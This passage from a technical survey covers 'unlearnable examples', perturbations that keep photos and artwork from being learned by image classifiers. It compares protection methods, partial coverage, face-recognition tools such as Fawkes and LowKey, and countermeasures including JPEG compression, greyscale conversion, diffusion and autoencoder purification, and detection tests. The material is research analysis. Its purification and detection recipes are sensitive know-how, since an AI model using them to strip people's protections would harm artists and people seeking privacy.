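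This is weak evidence for the claim, because a network that has learned to rely on faint noise will be sensitive to such noise whether or not the network is close to linear. Autoregressive noise also had one of the two largest effects in this test, even though a linear classifier sorts it poorly.

### What survives of the shortcut explanation

That failure on autoregressive noise was reported in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2023), which repeated Yu and colleagues' test with newer methods. Almost all the perturbations were again linearly separable, but the linear classifier correctly classified only 39.58% of the autoregressive ones, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Since autoregressive noise protects pictures very well, protection does not require linear separability.

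Linear separability does not guarantee protection either, although Yu and colleagues called it sufficient. Their own noise failed without the blocks. Random class-wise noise, which is separable as long as no two classes share a pattern, can also fail. In the 2022 experiments with autoregressive noise, a random class-wise pattern with an L2 norm of 1 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.45% but left VGG-19 at 81.98% and EfficientNet at 86.89%. At half that norm, ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, about the same as with unmodified pictures. A protector who finds that a linear model can separate the noise by class still has to test the protection by training several networks on the protected pictures.

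The broader idea, that networks learn the noise because it is easier to learn than the content, has held up better. LSP and autoregressive noise both work, although neither contains anything from the pictures. The most direct evidence again comes from moving perturbations to other pictures and checking whether the network's prediction follows them. Wu and colleagues found that it did for 72.43% of pictures with the one-pixel shortcut and 48.97% with error-minimising noise. Liu and colleagues measured 94.10% for LSP, 96.60% for PIL and 99.52% for autoregressive noise.

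REM, the variant of error-minimising noise built to survive adversarial training, is an exception. Its perturbations are linearly separable, but when they were added to other pictures, the network predicted the class associated with them only 17.71% of the time. The network must have learned something that depends on how the noise combines with the picture it was made for. Evidently, a network does not always use a pattern that is easy to recognise on its own.

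A stronger version of the idea, that networks learn the shortcut and nothing else, is wrong for several methods. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such networks on 5,000 clean pictures, error-minimising noise had left little for the new layer to use, but other methods had left much more:

| Protection during training | Highest accuracy after retraining the last layer |
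|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| LSP | 43.31% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70% |
| Neural tangent attack | 57.12% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 69.99% |

Networks trained on images with autoregressive noise learned their useful features in the first epochs, before they came to rely on the noise. Networks trained on adversarial examples kept learning better features throughout training, even as their own accuracy on clean pictures fell below chance. This fits the wrong-label explanation from the previous section, since a meaningless shortcut would not have that effect.

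These features are less useful to a trainer than the figures suggest, because someone with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures can train on those alone, which gave 81.01% accuracy in the 2022 experiments. But the features do mean that low accuracy alone does not prove that a model has learned nothing from the protected pictures.

Separability also makes some of the noise removable. The linear projection that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used against error-minimising noise raised accuracy from 25.75% to 87.99% for LSP and from 15.35% to 87.94% for the one-pixel shortcut, and it reached 82.21% on neural tangent attacks. It failed on autoregressive noise (13.03%), as expected, and on adversarial examples (14.74%), which is more surprising because their perturbations are perfectly separable. But the trainer has only the perturbed pictures, so the linear classifier used for the projection has to find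 the perturbations within them, where LSP's coarse squares stand out and adversarial noise does not. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) proposes nonlinear changes to the pictures to counter the noise that projection does not remove.

### Choosing among the three families

Published accuracies are a poor basis for choosing a method because they change when someone else repeats the experiment. For LSP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Yu and colleagues reported 13.54%, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues 25.75%, and Liu and colleagues 23.92%. Noise size may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues give an L2 norm of 1, whereas the original limit works out at 1.30. It cannot explain all of it, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the original limit. Accuracy for class-targeted adversarial examples was 6.25% in the original paper, then 7.96% and 19.11%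 in the same two later papers. For gradient alignment, the original paper reported 36.83%, and Yu and colleagues list 56.65%.

The table below therefore takes its accuracies from one set of experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which ResNet-18 reached 91.45% on clean CIFAR-10. They did not test the one-pixel shortcut, so its figures come from Wu and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy that a trainer regained with one countermeasure.

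| Method | What the protector needs | Time for CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Change to the picture | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | all pictures, labels, deep surrogate | 28 minutes | 24.82% | up to 8 levels | conversion to grey: 89.15% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | labels, deep surrogate trained on clean pictures | 11 hours | 19.11% | up to 8 levels | strong JPEG compression: 84.12% |
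| Adversarial, self-ensemble | the same, with saved checkpoints | 7 hours | 8.94% | up to 8 levels | strong JPEG compression: 87.08% |
| PIL | clean pictures, labels, linear classifier | 41 seconds | 12.87% | up to 8 levels | strong JPEG compression: 76.71% |
| Shortcut, LSP | labels | 3 seconds | 23.92% | L2 norm of 1 | linear projection: 87.99% |
| Shortcut, autoregressive | labels | 4 hours | 17.57% | L2 norm of 1 | strong JPEG compression: 87.64% |
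| Shortcut, CUDA | labels | 9 seconds | 24.74% | visible blur, about 22 levels on average | random pixel shifts: 71.90% |
| Shortcut, one pixel | all pictures of a class, labels | 30 seconds | 15.56% | one pixel, by any amount | Cutout and RandAugment: 79.70% |

Small differences in the accuracy column mean little, because PIL's result varied so much between runs. The ranking also depends on data augmentation. The figures in the column are for training with random crops and flips. Without this augmentation, accuracy was 35.90% with class-targeted adversarial examples, 16.06% with LSP and 10.35% with CUDA.

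The times are even less certain. For class-targeted adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues report half an hour, Yu and colleagues just over an hour, and Liu and colleagues 11 hours. Autoregressive noise needs no surrogate or GPU, and its inventors described it as quick to generate, so the four hours may reflect slow code more than the method.

A protector with the whole dataset and little computing power has good reason to start with PIL, which came second in accuracy and took under a minute. Self-ensemble protection did slightly better but took hours. With JPEG compression at a routine quality setting of 80, accuracy rose to 49.66% under self-ensemble protection, compared with 36.97% for PIL and 31.74% for LSP. A platform that receives pictures one at a time, or an artist with only a few works, may prefer LSP or autoregressive noise, which need no other pictures. With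 any of these methods, someone has to assign each picture to a class, and all the methods in the table assume that the trainer will use the same classes.

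## How much of the data must be protected, and how long protection lasts

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from experiments in which the protector altered every training picture, but a scraper's collection is seldom fully protected. Fowl and colleagues note that clean pictures can come from other websites or from scrapes made before the owner began protecting anything. Huang and colleagues expect that many web users would never apply protective noise. If Cara began protecting uploads tomorrow, a trainer could still combine the protected images with surviving copies of the 12 million unprotected ones that one person scraped in August 2026.

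### What protected pictures add to a mixture

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise error-minimising noise to a random share of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then trained one ResNet-18 on the full mixture and another on the clean pictures alone. With every picture protected, the first model's accuracy was 19.93%. With 80% protected, it was 86.85%, but the clean pictures accounted for most of this, since the model trained on them alone reached 84.30%. Adding the 40,000 protected pictures therefore raised accuracy by 2.55 points. Without the noise, the same pictures would have raised it by 10.65 points, to 94.95%.

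This comparison gives a measure of protection for mixed data:

share of value removed = (all clean − mixture) / (all clean − clean part alone).

The denominator is how much the pictures would have added without protection, and the numerator is how much of that gain the trainer lost. A share of 0% means the protected pictures are as useful as the originals, 100% means they add nothing, and above 100% the trainer would do better without them. In the example, the share is 8.10 / 10.65, or 76%.

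| Pictures protected | Clean part alone | Mixture | Value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 0.57 / 1.20 = 48% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 1.85 / 2.39 = 77% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 3.05 / 5.18 = 59% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 8.10 / 10.65 = 76% |

Class-wise noise removed 59%, 82%, 74% and 72% at the same four levels. The variation between levels probably means little, because Huang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread. An error of 0.3 points in the mixture's accuracy shifts the share removed by 25 percentage points at 20% coverage, but by only 3 at 80%. The paper also reports two accuracies for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, 94.95% and 94.77%. Using the lower one reduces the share at 20% coverage from 48% to 38% but hardly changes the share at 80%.

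The number of training steps can also distort the comparison. A model trained on a fifth of the pictures for the usual number of passes takes only a fifth as many steps, which may leave it undertrained. Liu and colleagues avoided this by repeating the clean pictures until the set was its original size. Trained on only the clean 40% of the pictures, their model reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% with PIL noise made almost no difference. In their comparison, 45,000 protected pictures helped less than 5,000 additional clean ones would have.

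### Contributing little and doing harm

These results support the claim that protected pictures contribute little to a model, but not the claim that protection harms the trainer's model, although accuracies near 10% can give that impression. When 20% of the pictures were protected, the trainer's model lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. The first claim is enough for an artist who only wants nobody to profit from their work, but a platform that hopes to deter scrapers needs the second to be true.

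Liu and colleagues explain the difference with the gradients. Suppose a share α of the training pictures is protected. Let g be the average gradient on the clean pictures and u the average gradient on the protected ones. A small training step of size η then changes the loss on the clean pictures by

−η × [α (g · u) + (1 − α) ‖g‖²].

If the two gradients are at right angles, g · u is zero and the first term disappears. The clean loss still falls with every step, but at 1 − α times the rate. With 80% of the pictures protected, each step reduces the loss by a fifth as much, but the protected pictures don't counteract what the model learns from the clean ones. They would do that only if g · u were negative.

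To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues trained networks on data protected with eight methods and measured the cosine between the gradients of clean pictures and of their protected copies. The cosine was between 0.62 and 0.73 at the start of training, and after one epoch it was almost 1 for class-targeted adversarial examples, self-ensemble protection and autoregressive noise. By the tenth epoch, it was within 0.1 of zero for every method. The assumption therefore fails early in training, when protected pictures push the weights in much the same direction as clean ones and so help the model. That fits the small gains in Huang and colleagues' mixtures. But these networks saw only protected data, so the results are weaker evidence of how the gradients behave in a mixture.

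Fowl et al. and Yu et al. also trained models on mixtures of protected and clean data, and on the clean part of each mixture alone. The shares of value removed below are calculated from these models' accuracies. In each case, the adversarial noise is generated with Fowl et al.'s method.

| Noise and dataset | 90% protected | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues) | 78% | 96% | 83% | 75% |
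| LSP, CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues) | 74% | 102% | 78% | 87% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues) | 78% | 79% | 109% | 125% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 (Fowl and colleagues) | 75% | 95% | 113% | 138% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet (Fowl and colleagues) | 88% | 94% | 142% | 137% |

Error-minimising noise at 80% coverage removed 96% of the protected images' training value in this experiment, but 76% in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that such figures are only rough estimates. Across the three papers, protected images usually lost at least three quarters of their value when they made up at least half of the dataset.

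Adversarial noise is the only type with repeated signs of harm. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues' model reached 92.20% accuracy when half the training pictures were protected, compared with 92.48% when it was trained on the clean half alone. This gap is larger than the spread they report for each figure, which is under 0.1 points. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 61.20% and 62.79%. A trainer would hardly notice losses this small, and could avoid them by discarding the protected pictures.

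A method that does well at full coverage may not be the best when only part of the data is protected. When Liu and colleagues protected 90% of CIFAR-10, self-ensemble protection left the highest accuracy of eight methods, 82.47%, although it had left the lowest at full coverage. Error-minimising noise left the lowest, 70.37%, close to the 68.78% their model reached when trained on only the clean 10%. Class-targeted adversarial examples left 80.40%. This agrees with the retraining experiments in the previous section, where networks learned many useful features from adversarial examples and almost none from error-minimising noise. But Yu and colleagues found hardly any difference between three methods at 90% coverage, and Liu and colleagues' figures are noisy. At 10% coverage, all eight methods left accuracy slightly above the 91.45% they list for fully clean data in another experiment, which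 must be chance.

Newer methods have changed little here. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports accuracy slightly lower than with clean training when its noise covers 10% to 30% of the pictures, and slightly higher when it covers more. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) counts its method as successful if training on the mixture gives no better results than training on the clean part alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger effect, with only 69.68% accuracy from a half-protected mixture, compared with 91.16% from its clean half alone.

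### Protecting one class or one person

Noise can protect a single class even when the rest of the dataset is clean. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, they added noise to every bird picture in CIFAR-10 and to no other pictures. With class-wise noise, the trained model misclassified almost every clean test picture of a bird. Sample-wise noise worked somewhat less well. The model rarely mistook other things for birds, because it had learned to associate the label "bird" with the noise, which ordinary pictures don't contain. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports the same one-sided confusion with its own method.

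Yu and colleagues protected one, three or five randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the protected classes was between 0.6% and 3.1%, for both LSP and error-minimising noise. On the other classes, it stayed between 93.2% and 94.7%. A hospital could in principle protect only the scans that show a certain disease, and a model trained on its data would still work for everything else.

The same approach can protect individual people in face recognition, where each person is a separate class. Huang and colleagues protected the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace collection, less than half a percent. To imitate a user with little data, they computed the noise on 100 people from another collection, CelebA. An Inception-ResNet network trained on WebFace with these protected photographs recognised the 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, compared with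 86% for everyone else. In the same test, the recognition rate for protected people was 8% with Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted adversarial examples, as mentioned earlier, and 13.6% with Yu and colleagues' LSP, which needed no additional faces.

These three figures are a weak basis for ranking the methods, since Yu and colleagues took the 16% from the original paper instead of repeating the experiment, and Fowl and colleagues' comparison figures match it too. A random guess among 10,575 people would be right about once in 10,000 attempts, so even at 8% the model recognises a protected person several hundred times more often than chance. That accuracy would make a tagging feature useless, but it might not reassure someone hiding from a stalker who has 20 photographs.

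The result also depends on how many unprotected pictures are in the same class. A trainer who sorts pictures by subject would group one artist's protected cat pictures with thousands of unprotected ones, and the model would learn to recognise cats as usual.

### Why face verification held up better

Face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, was much less affected. A verification system uses a feature extractor, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers, and measures how similar the two lists are, so it can work on people who were not in its training data. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with the 50 protected people still verified them well, though less well than the unprotected people. The model had learned how faces differ by training on the 10,525 unprotected people. They note that 2,622 people, about a quarter of WebFace,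 are enough to train a good extractor.

Protecting all of WebFace caused verification to fail. The test used 6,000 pairs of photographs from a separate collection and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model rates a pair showing the same person as more similar than a pair showing different people. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

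An individual cannot achieve this kind of full coverage, because their photographs are only ever a tiny fraction of the data used to train a feature extractor. The 16%, 8% and 13.6% figures therefore apply to a trainer who builds a classifier with one output per person. Large face-search systems commonly compare features instead. Features learned from other people's data also weaken protection outside face recognition.

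### An attempt to do harm at partial coverage

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, set out to damage the trainer's model even when the training set contains clean pictures. They suspect that earlier formulas fail in this setting because their two levels conflict. The trainer minimises the loss on clean pictures, while the protector tries to maximise the loss on other pictures from the same source. Their method, parameter matching, aims instead for a particular set of bad weights:

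1. Give every picture to be protected a random wrong label, and train a "destination model" on these together with some correctly labelled clean pictures. It will perform badly.
2. Alongside it, train a second model on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels, together with the same clean pictures.
3. After each training step, adjust the perturbations to bring the second model's weights closer to those of the destination model.

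The quantity that step 3 minimises is

‖a′ − b′‖² / ‖a′ − a‖²,

where a and a′ are the destination model's weights before and after the step, and b′ is the second model's weights after it. Dividing by the length of the destination model's own step keeps the measure useful late in training, when all steps become short. The protector does not know which clean pictures the trainer has, so Yu and Sakuma use similar ones in their place.

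On CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean data reached 94.2%, the accuracy was as follows, averaged over ten runs:

| Largest change per value | 20% protected | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16 levels | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25 levels | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

With a limit of 25 levels and 80% coverage, parameter matching left accuracy at 57.8% when the protector knew the trainer's clean pictures. Seven earlier methods left it between 86.4% and 93.8% at the same coverage, and all had the same limit except CUDA, which has none. Training on only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 gave 84% to 88% in the three sets of experiments above, so the pictures protected by parameter matching do harm the model. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 50.6% at 40% coverage and to 37.3% at 80%. Adversarial training,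 which is effective against most earlier methods, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 60.2% to 63.4%.

The method needs visible changes to work well. It is unremarkable at the usual limit of 8 levels, and a change of 25 levels guarantees a PSNR of only 20.2 dB, compared with 30.1 dB at 8 levels. Few photographers would accept that much distortion. The method also requires a large share of the training data to be protected. Yu and Sakuma argue that 40% is reasonable, because a trainer who wanted to stay below it would need to find more clean pictures than the protected dataset contains, and could then do without that dataset. This makes sense for a specialised collection, such as scans of a rare disease. But Cara's 12 million pictures would reach 40% only if the whole training set contained no more than 30 million, and a single artist could not reach that share.

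A trainer who knows about parameter matching can also detect it by training a separate model on the data from each source and testing all of them on clean pictures. The model trained on the protected source does very badly, and Yu and Sakuma identified that source every time. They argue that the owner still gets what they wanted, because the trainer has to do extra training and then throws the protected pictures away. This is fair, but throwing the pictures away also prevents the harm to the model, which was the reason for using a stronger perturbation.

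### Published pictures cannot be changed, but trainers can wait

Protecting all of the data today may not protect it from later training methods. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that protection cannot last for photographs of faces. The trainer can keep photographs already collected until a single model resists their perturbations, so the user needs perturbations that work against every future model. Better protection for new uploads does not help, because the trainer can still use the old photographs. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

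Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, which perturb portraits so that a feature extractor places them far from the person's real face. Both tools are closely related to the adversarial family, but they target existing extractors rather than the training of a new one. The researchers used photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity at a time as the user and perturbed all of that person's training photographs. The system then matched each clean test photograph to the most similar one it had. The researchers averaged the results over 20 such users.

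The system got 55% to 77% of the users' test photographs wrong when it used an ordinary extractor, compared with 8% for people without protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then simulated a trainer who knows about the tools. They ran public photographs of other people through the tools and fine-tuned the extractor to produce the same output for the original and perturbed versions. After that, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. A detector trained in a similar way found 99.8% of the perturbed photographs. A tool that used secret random settings for each user might prevent this, but designing one is an open problem.

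A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can switch to another extractor. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on the extractor it was designed for. The April 2021 update caused an error rate of 100% on its own target and worked on several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model, and CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP, with an error rate of 16%. Updating did not protect people who had already used the first version of Fawkes. When half of a user's photographs had the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate on the new version's own target was 6%.

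These experiments are weaker evidence about how long protection lasts than they appear. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The first Fawkes also failed against older extractors. LowKey still worked against MagFace, which came out two months later. The face experiments mainly show that protection fails against models its designers did not plan for, whether or not those models are newer.

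Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly. They computed adversarial examples on ImageNet against four models that were current in 2015, with a perturbation limit of 16 levels. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of these examples correctly, compared with 76% of the clean pictures. For a vision transformer from October 2020, the figures were 57% and 83%. Newer models did not always do better on the adversarial examples, since one from 2018 reached 49% and one from 2019 only 26%. The test also covered only attempts to fool models that were already trained, and the results could differ for models trained on perturbed pictures.

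However, the history of unlearnable examples fits the argument. Huang and colleagues published class-wise error-minimising noise in 2021. Two years later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published a linear projection that undoes most of the noise's effect, and it works on any protected files that someone had kept in the meantime.

A single unprotected photograph was enough to break the protection in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, and most people have many online, some of them posted by others. A trainer could also collect only photographs from before the first protection tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than perturbations. A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020), a paper on another tool for hiding faces, instead cites the result as a reason to seek protection that does not rely on poisoning the training data.

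### What delay and added cost are worth

Some researchers argue that protection can be useful even if it is temporary or incomplete. Liu and colleagues concede that models can always relearn from protected pictures, because the visual content is still there. But like Chen and colleagues, they count the extra computation and lower accuracy of adversarial training in the protector's favour, and they call this a "practical victory". PIL noise is quick to compute, so the protector needs far less computation than the trainer. Yu and Sakuma make a similar point about the effort of checking every source.

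How much this protection is worth depends on whether the trainer has to overcome it once or for every new model. Adversarial training adds computation each time a model is trained. An extractor that resists Fawkes and LowKey has to be trained only once, and it then works on the photographs of everyone who used those tools. The trainer doesn't have to give up accuracy either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more robust extractor, which the system consulted only when MagFace was unsure. The combined system matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on clean photographs, and fewer than 2% of them had to go through both models.

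Delay is most useful for data that lose their value quickly. A studio that shows concept art for a game may only need protection until the game is out, and a news agency earns most of its money from a photograph in the first days. A face or a medical history stays sensitive for decades, and an artist's style may do so for a whole career. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that protection can leave cautious people worse off if they post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Owners of data that stay sensitive for a long time should therefore publish only what they would publish without protection.

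## Compression, filtering and purification

A picture usually changes several times between its upload and its use in training. The platform re-saves it as a JPEG and makes smaller copies for phones and previews, and a scraper may collect one of those copies instead of the original. The trainer then shrinks the pictures to the size the network accepts, often 224 × 224 pixels, and randomly crops, flips or recolours them as augmentation. Platforms and trainers do this to save storage or to get a better model, so a protector has to expect it even from a trainer who doesn't know about unlearnable examples.

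Resizing alone can remove a fine perturbation. Suppose a photograph is 3,000 pixels high and the protector has randomly raised or lowered every brightness value by 8 levels. When the trainer shrinks the photograph to a height of 224 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about 13 × 13 old ones, and the shifts mostly cancel, leaving about 0.6 of a level. A coarse pattern would survive. Experiments on CIFAR-10 do not show this effect because researchers add the perturbation to pictures already at the network's input size.

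Ordinary augmentation can also greatly weaken the protection. In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepAA, which chooses augmentations automatically. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 25.08% to 56.05% and a larger network's from 21.38% to 66.14%. It also raised the larger network's accuracy on unprotected pictures from 95.52% to 96.54%, so a trainer has good reason to use it even when the data is unprotected. On photographs of 200 people's faces with the same kind of noise, accuracy rose from about 1.5% to between 36% and 49%, depending on the network.

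### Why greyscale and JPEG remove different perturbations

Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) showed in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* that simple compression could effectively undo these perturbations, when many researchers still believed that no practical and effective method existed. They tried greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (storing fewer brightness levels) on 12 protection methods. Choosing the best operation for each method restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average.

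Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one weighted average:

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

Taking the weighted average of the colours removes a perturbation that raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4, because the average changes by only 0.04 of a level. A perturbation that raises all three colours by 8 remains, since the average also rises by 8.

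JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from one flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of every pattern:

stored strength = step × round(strength / step).

The steps are larger for fine patterns because these matter less to human viewers, as *Shield* (2018), a study of JPEG as a defence against adversarial examples, explains. They also grow as the quality setting falls. In the standard table for brightness, the step for the finest pattern is 20 at quality 90 and 99 at quality 50. Suppose a perturbation adds this pattern at a strength of 20 to a patch of clear sky, changing each pixel by up to 5 levels. At quality 90, 20 / 20 = 1, so the pattern survives. At quality 50, 20 / 99 rounds to zero, so the pattern is removed. A perturbation that lightens the whole block by 8 levels is much harder to remove,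 because it raises the strength of the flat tone by 64, four times the step of 16 at quality 50.

Liu, Zhao and Larson found that the kind of perturbation depends on how much the surrogate model has been trained. A barely trained surrogate, as used for error-minimising noise, produces coarse patterns that differ between colour channels, so greyscale conversion works well against them. A fully trained surrogate, as used in adversarial methods, produces fine patterns that JPEG compression removes.

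Meng, Yi and colleagues later ran the same operations on more methods, as part of a paper that proposes a sturdier one, *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024). The table gives the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Protection | No processing | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59% | 92.80% | 90.89% | 85.22% |
| Error-minimising noise | 10.10% | 69.29% | 87.82% | 84.80% |
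| REM | 29.00% | 69.83% | 77.65% | 84.15% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 25.90% | 26.36% | 90.31% | 84.77% |
| LSP | 19.07% | 82.47% | 57.87% | 83.01% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.31% | 34.81% | 89.63% | 85.08% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 16.53% | 16.65% | 57.00% | 82.79% |

On unprotected data (first row), greyscale lowers accuracy by about 2 points and JPEG at quality 10 by about 9. At that quality, accuracy on every protected dataset was within 3 points of accuracy on the unprotected one, so compression caused nearly all the remaining loss. JPEG at quality 50 lowers accuracy less, and it almost completely reversed the effect of the adversarial examples and autoregressive noise. It did much less against LSP, whose coarse 8 × 8 squares are the kind of pattern that JPEG preserves.

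The loss of accuracy is greater when a model has to tell more classes apart. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that on clean CIFAR-100, JPEG compression at quality 10 lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 57.8%, and greyscale conversion lowered it to 71.8%. A trainer who needs a model for 100 similar classes would lose a lot of accuracy by compressing every image this heavily.

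The two sets of experiments give different results for greyscale against error-minimising noise. Jiang and colleagues list 93.0% for Image Shortcut Squeezing, whereas Meng and colleagues measured 69.29%. The earlier comparison of the three families gave 89.15%, which is closer to the first figure. Someone protecting their data who measured 69% might conclude that some protection remained, even though another trainer could remove nearly all of it.

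Quality 10 compresses images far more than the settings websites normally use, so these results do not mean that an ordinary upload destroys the protection. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that error-minimising noise, class-targeted adversarial examples, self-ensemble protection and LSP largely kept their effect at quality 90. They also designed perturbations to survive compression, but these did not solve the problem.

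### Purification with a generative model

Compression discards the same kind of detail from every picture, whether it comes from the original image or the perturbation. Purification uses a model of what pictures normally look like to rebuild each one without the perturbation. The trainer purifies the dataset once and can then train any network on the result in the usual way.

Most purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures. Purification first adds noise to the protected picture x + δ:

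noisy picture = √a × (x + δ) + √(1 − a) × random noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the trainer adds more noise. With brightness running from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, a = 0.9 shrinks an 8-level perturbation only slightly, to 7.6 levels, but buries it in random noise with a typical size of 40 levels. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in what it expects to find, which does not include the perturbation. If the trainer adds too little noise, some of the perturbation survives. If they add too much, a cat may come back with a different face.

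AVATAR, published in March 2023, applies an ordinary diffusion model in this way. In its main experiments, the model was trained on the original clean training pictures, which the protector withholds. A trainer who had those pictures would not need the protected ones, so AVATAR's results alone are weak evidence of what a real scraper could do.

Jiang and colleagues remove that assumption by training the diffusion model on other, unprotected pictures without labels. They use the model to move each protected picture onto the "manifold", the small fraction of possible pixel combinations that look like real photographs, and call the results learnable examples. At every denoising step, they also pull the picture towards the protected version, using both the pixel difference and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. This preserves the content, and is safe because the protector has already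 made the protected version look like the original. They add a moderate amount of noise and repeat the process several times, which worked better than one pass with a lot of noise.

The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training on clean data gave 95.3%:

| Purifier | Pictures it learned from | Error-minimising noise | REM | LSP | Class-targeted adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
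| None | – | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| AVATAR | the 50,000 clean originals | 91.0% | 88.5% | 85.7% | 90.7% |
| Learnable examples | 10,000 others from CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| Learnable examples | CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | – | 89.1% | – |
| Learnable examples | house numbers | 89.3% | – | 85.6% | – |

The third row is flawed because the 10,000 other pictures were the CIFAR-10 test set, which Jiang and colleagues also used to measure the classifier's accuracy. The purifier therefore learned from the test pictures, though not from their labels. This made little difference, since a purifier trained only on CIFAR-100 (next row) did nearly as well. Even a purifier trained only on photographs of house numbers restored most of the accuracy, although the pictures came out blurred. Purification was less effective when the protected dataset was CIFAR-100, where accuracy reached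 52.9% with error-minimising noise, compared with 78.8% for clean data.

These results are bad news for most protectors, because a trainer can easily find photographs that resemble theirs and doesn't need many. Starting from a diffusion model already trained on another dataset cut the additional training from 80,000 steps to 1,000 with no loss of accuracy. A collection that looks like nothing else on the web, such as scans from a new kind of microscope, is better protected, but the house-number experiment suggests that this would only slow the trainer down.

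A trainer with no clean pictures at all can use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) trains one on the protected dataset itself, by minimising the sum over all pictures of

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ × max(R, limit).

Here x is the protected image, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and p̂ is a second decoder's estimate of the perturbation. The rate R measures how much information the code carries, and λ sets the weight of the limit on it. The first term keeps the rebuilt image close to the protected one. The second term trains the second decoder to reproduce whatever the rebuilt image lacks, using a vector learned for each class.

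The trainer runs this method twice. In the first run, a low limit keeps much of a strong perturbation out of the rebuilt pictures, so the second decoder learns it, and the trainer subtracts that decoder's estimate from the originals. The second run starts again on the resulting pictures, with a higher limit that preserves more detail. The method needs only the protected files and their labels, which anyone scraping data to train a classifier already has. Zhang and colleagues count it, along with compression and projection, among the countermeasures applied before training to make protected data learnable again.

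### Detecting and filtering protected data

A trainer who suspects that a dataset is protected can first run the test of Zhu and colleagues, which flags a dataset if a simple network learns more than 70% of its pictures. The result can depend on the network. On CIFAR-100 protected with REM, a purely linear network learned only 40.25% of the pictures, so the test missed the protection, while a two-layer network learned 89.94%. With the two-layer network and the 70% threshold, the test flagged no clean datasets and missed one protected dataset.

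These tests assess a whole dataset and cannot identify individual protected pictures. They also become unreliable when many of the pictures are clean. A second test, which shifts the brightness of every picture before training, detected all five kinds of noise that Zhu and colleagues tried when 60% of the pictures were protected, but missed class-wise error-minimising noise and REM at 40%. However, a trainer can test each website's pictures separately, as with parameter matching, so a platform that protects every upload would be detectable even within a much larger collection.

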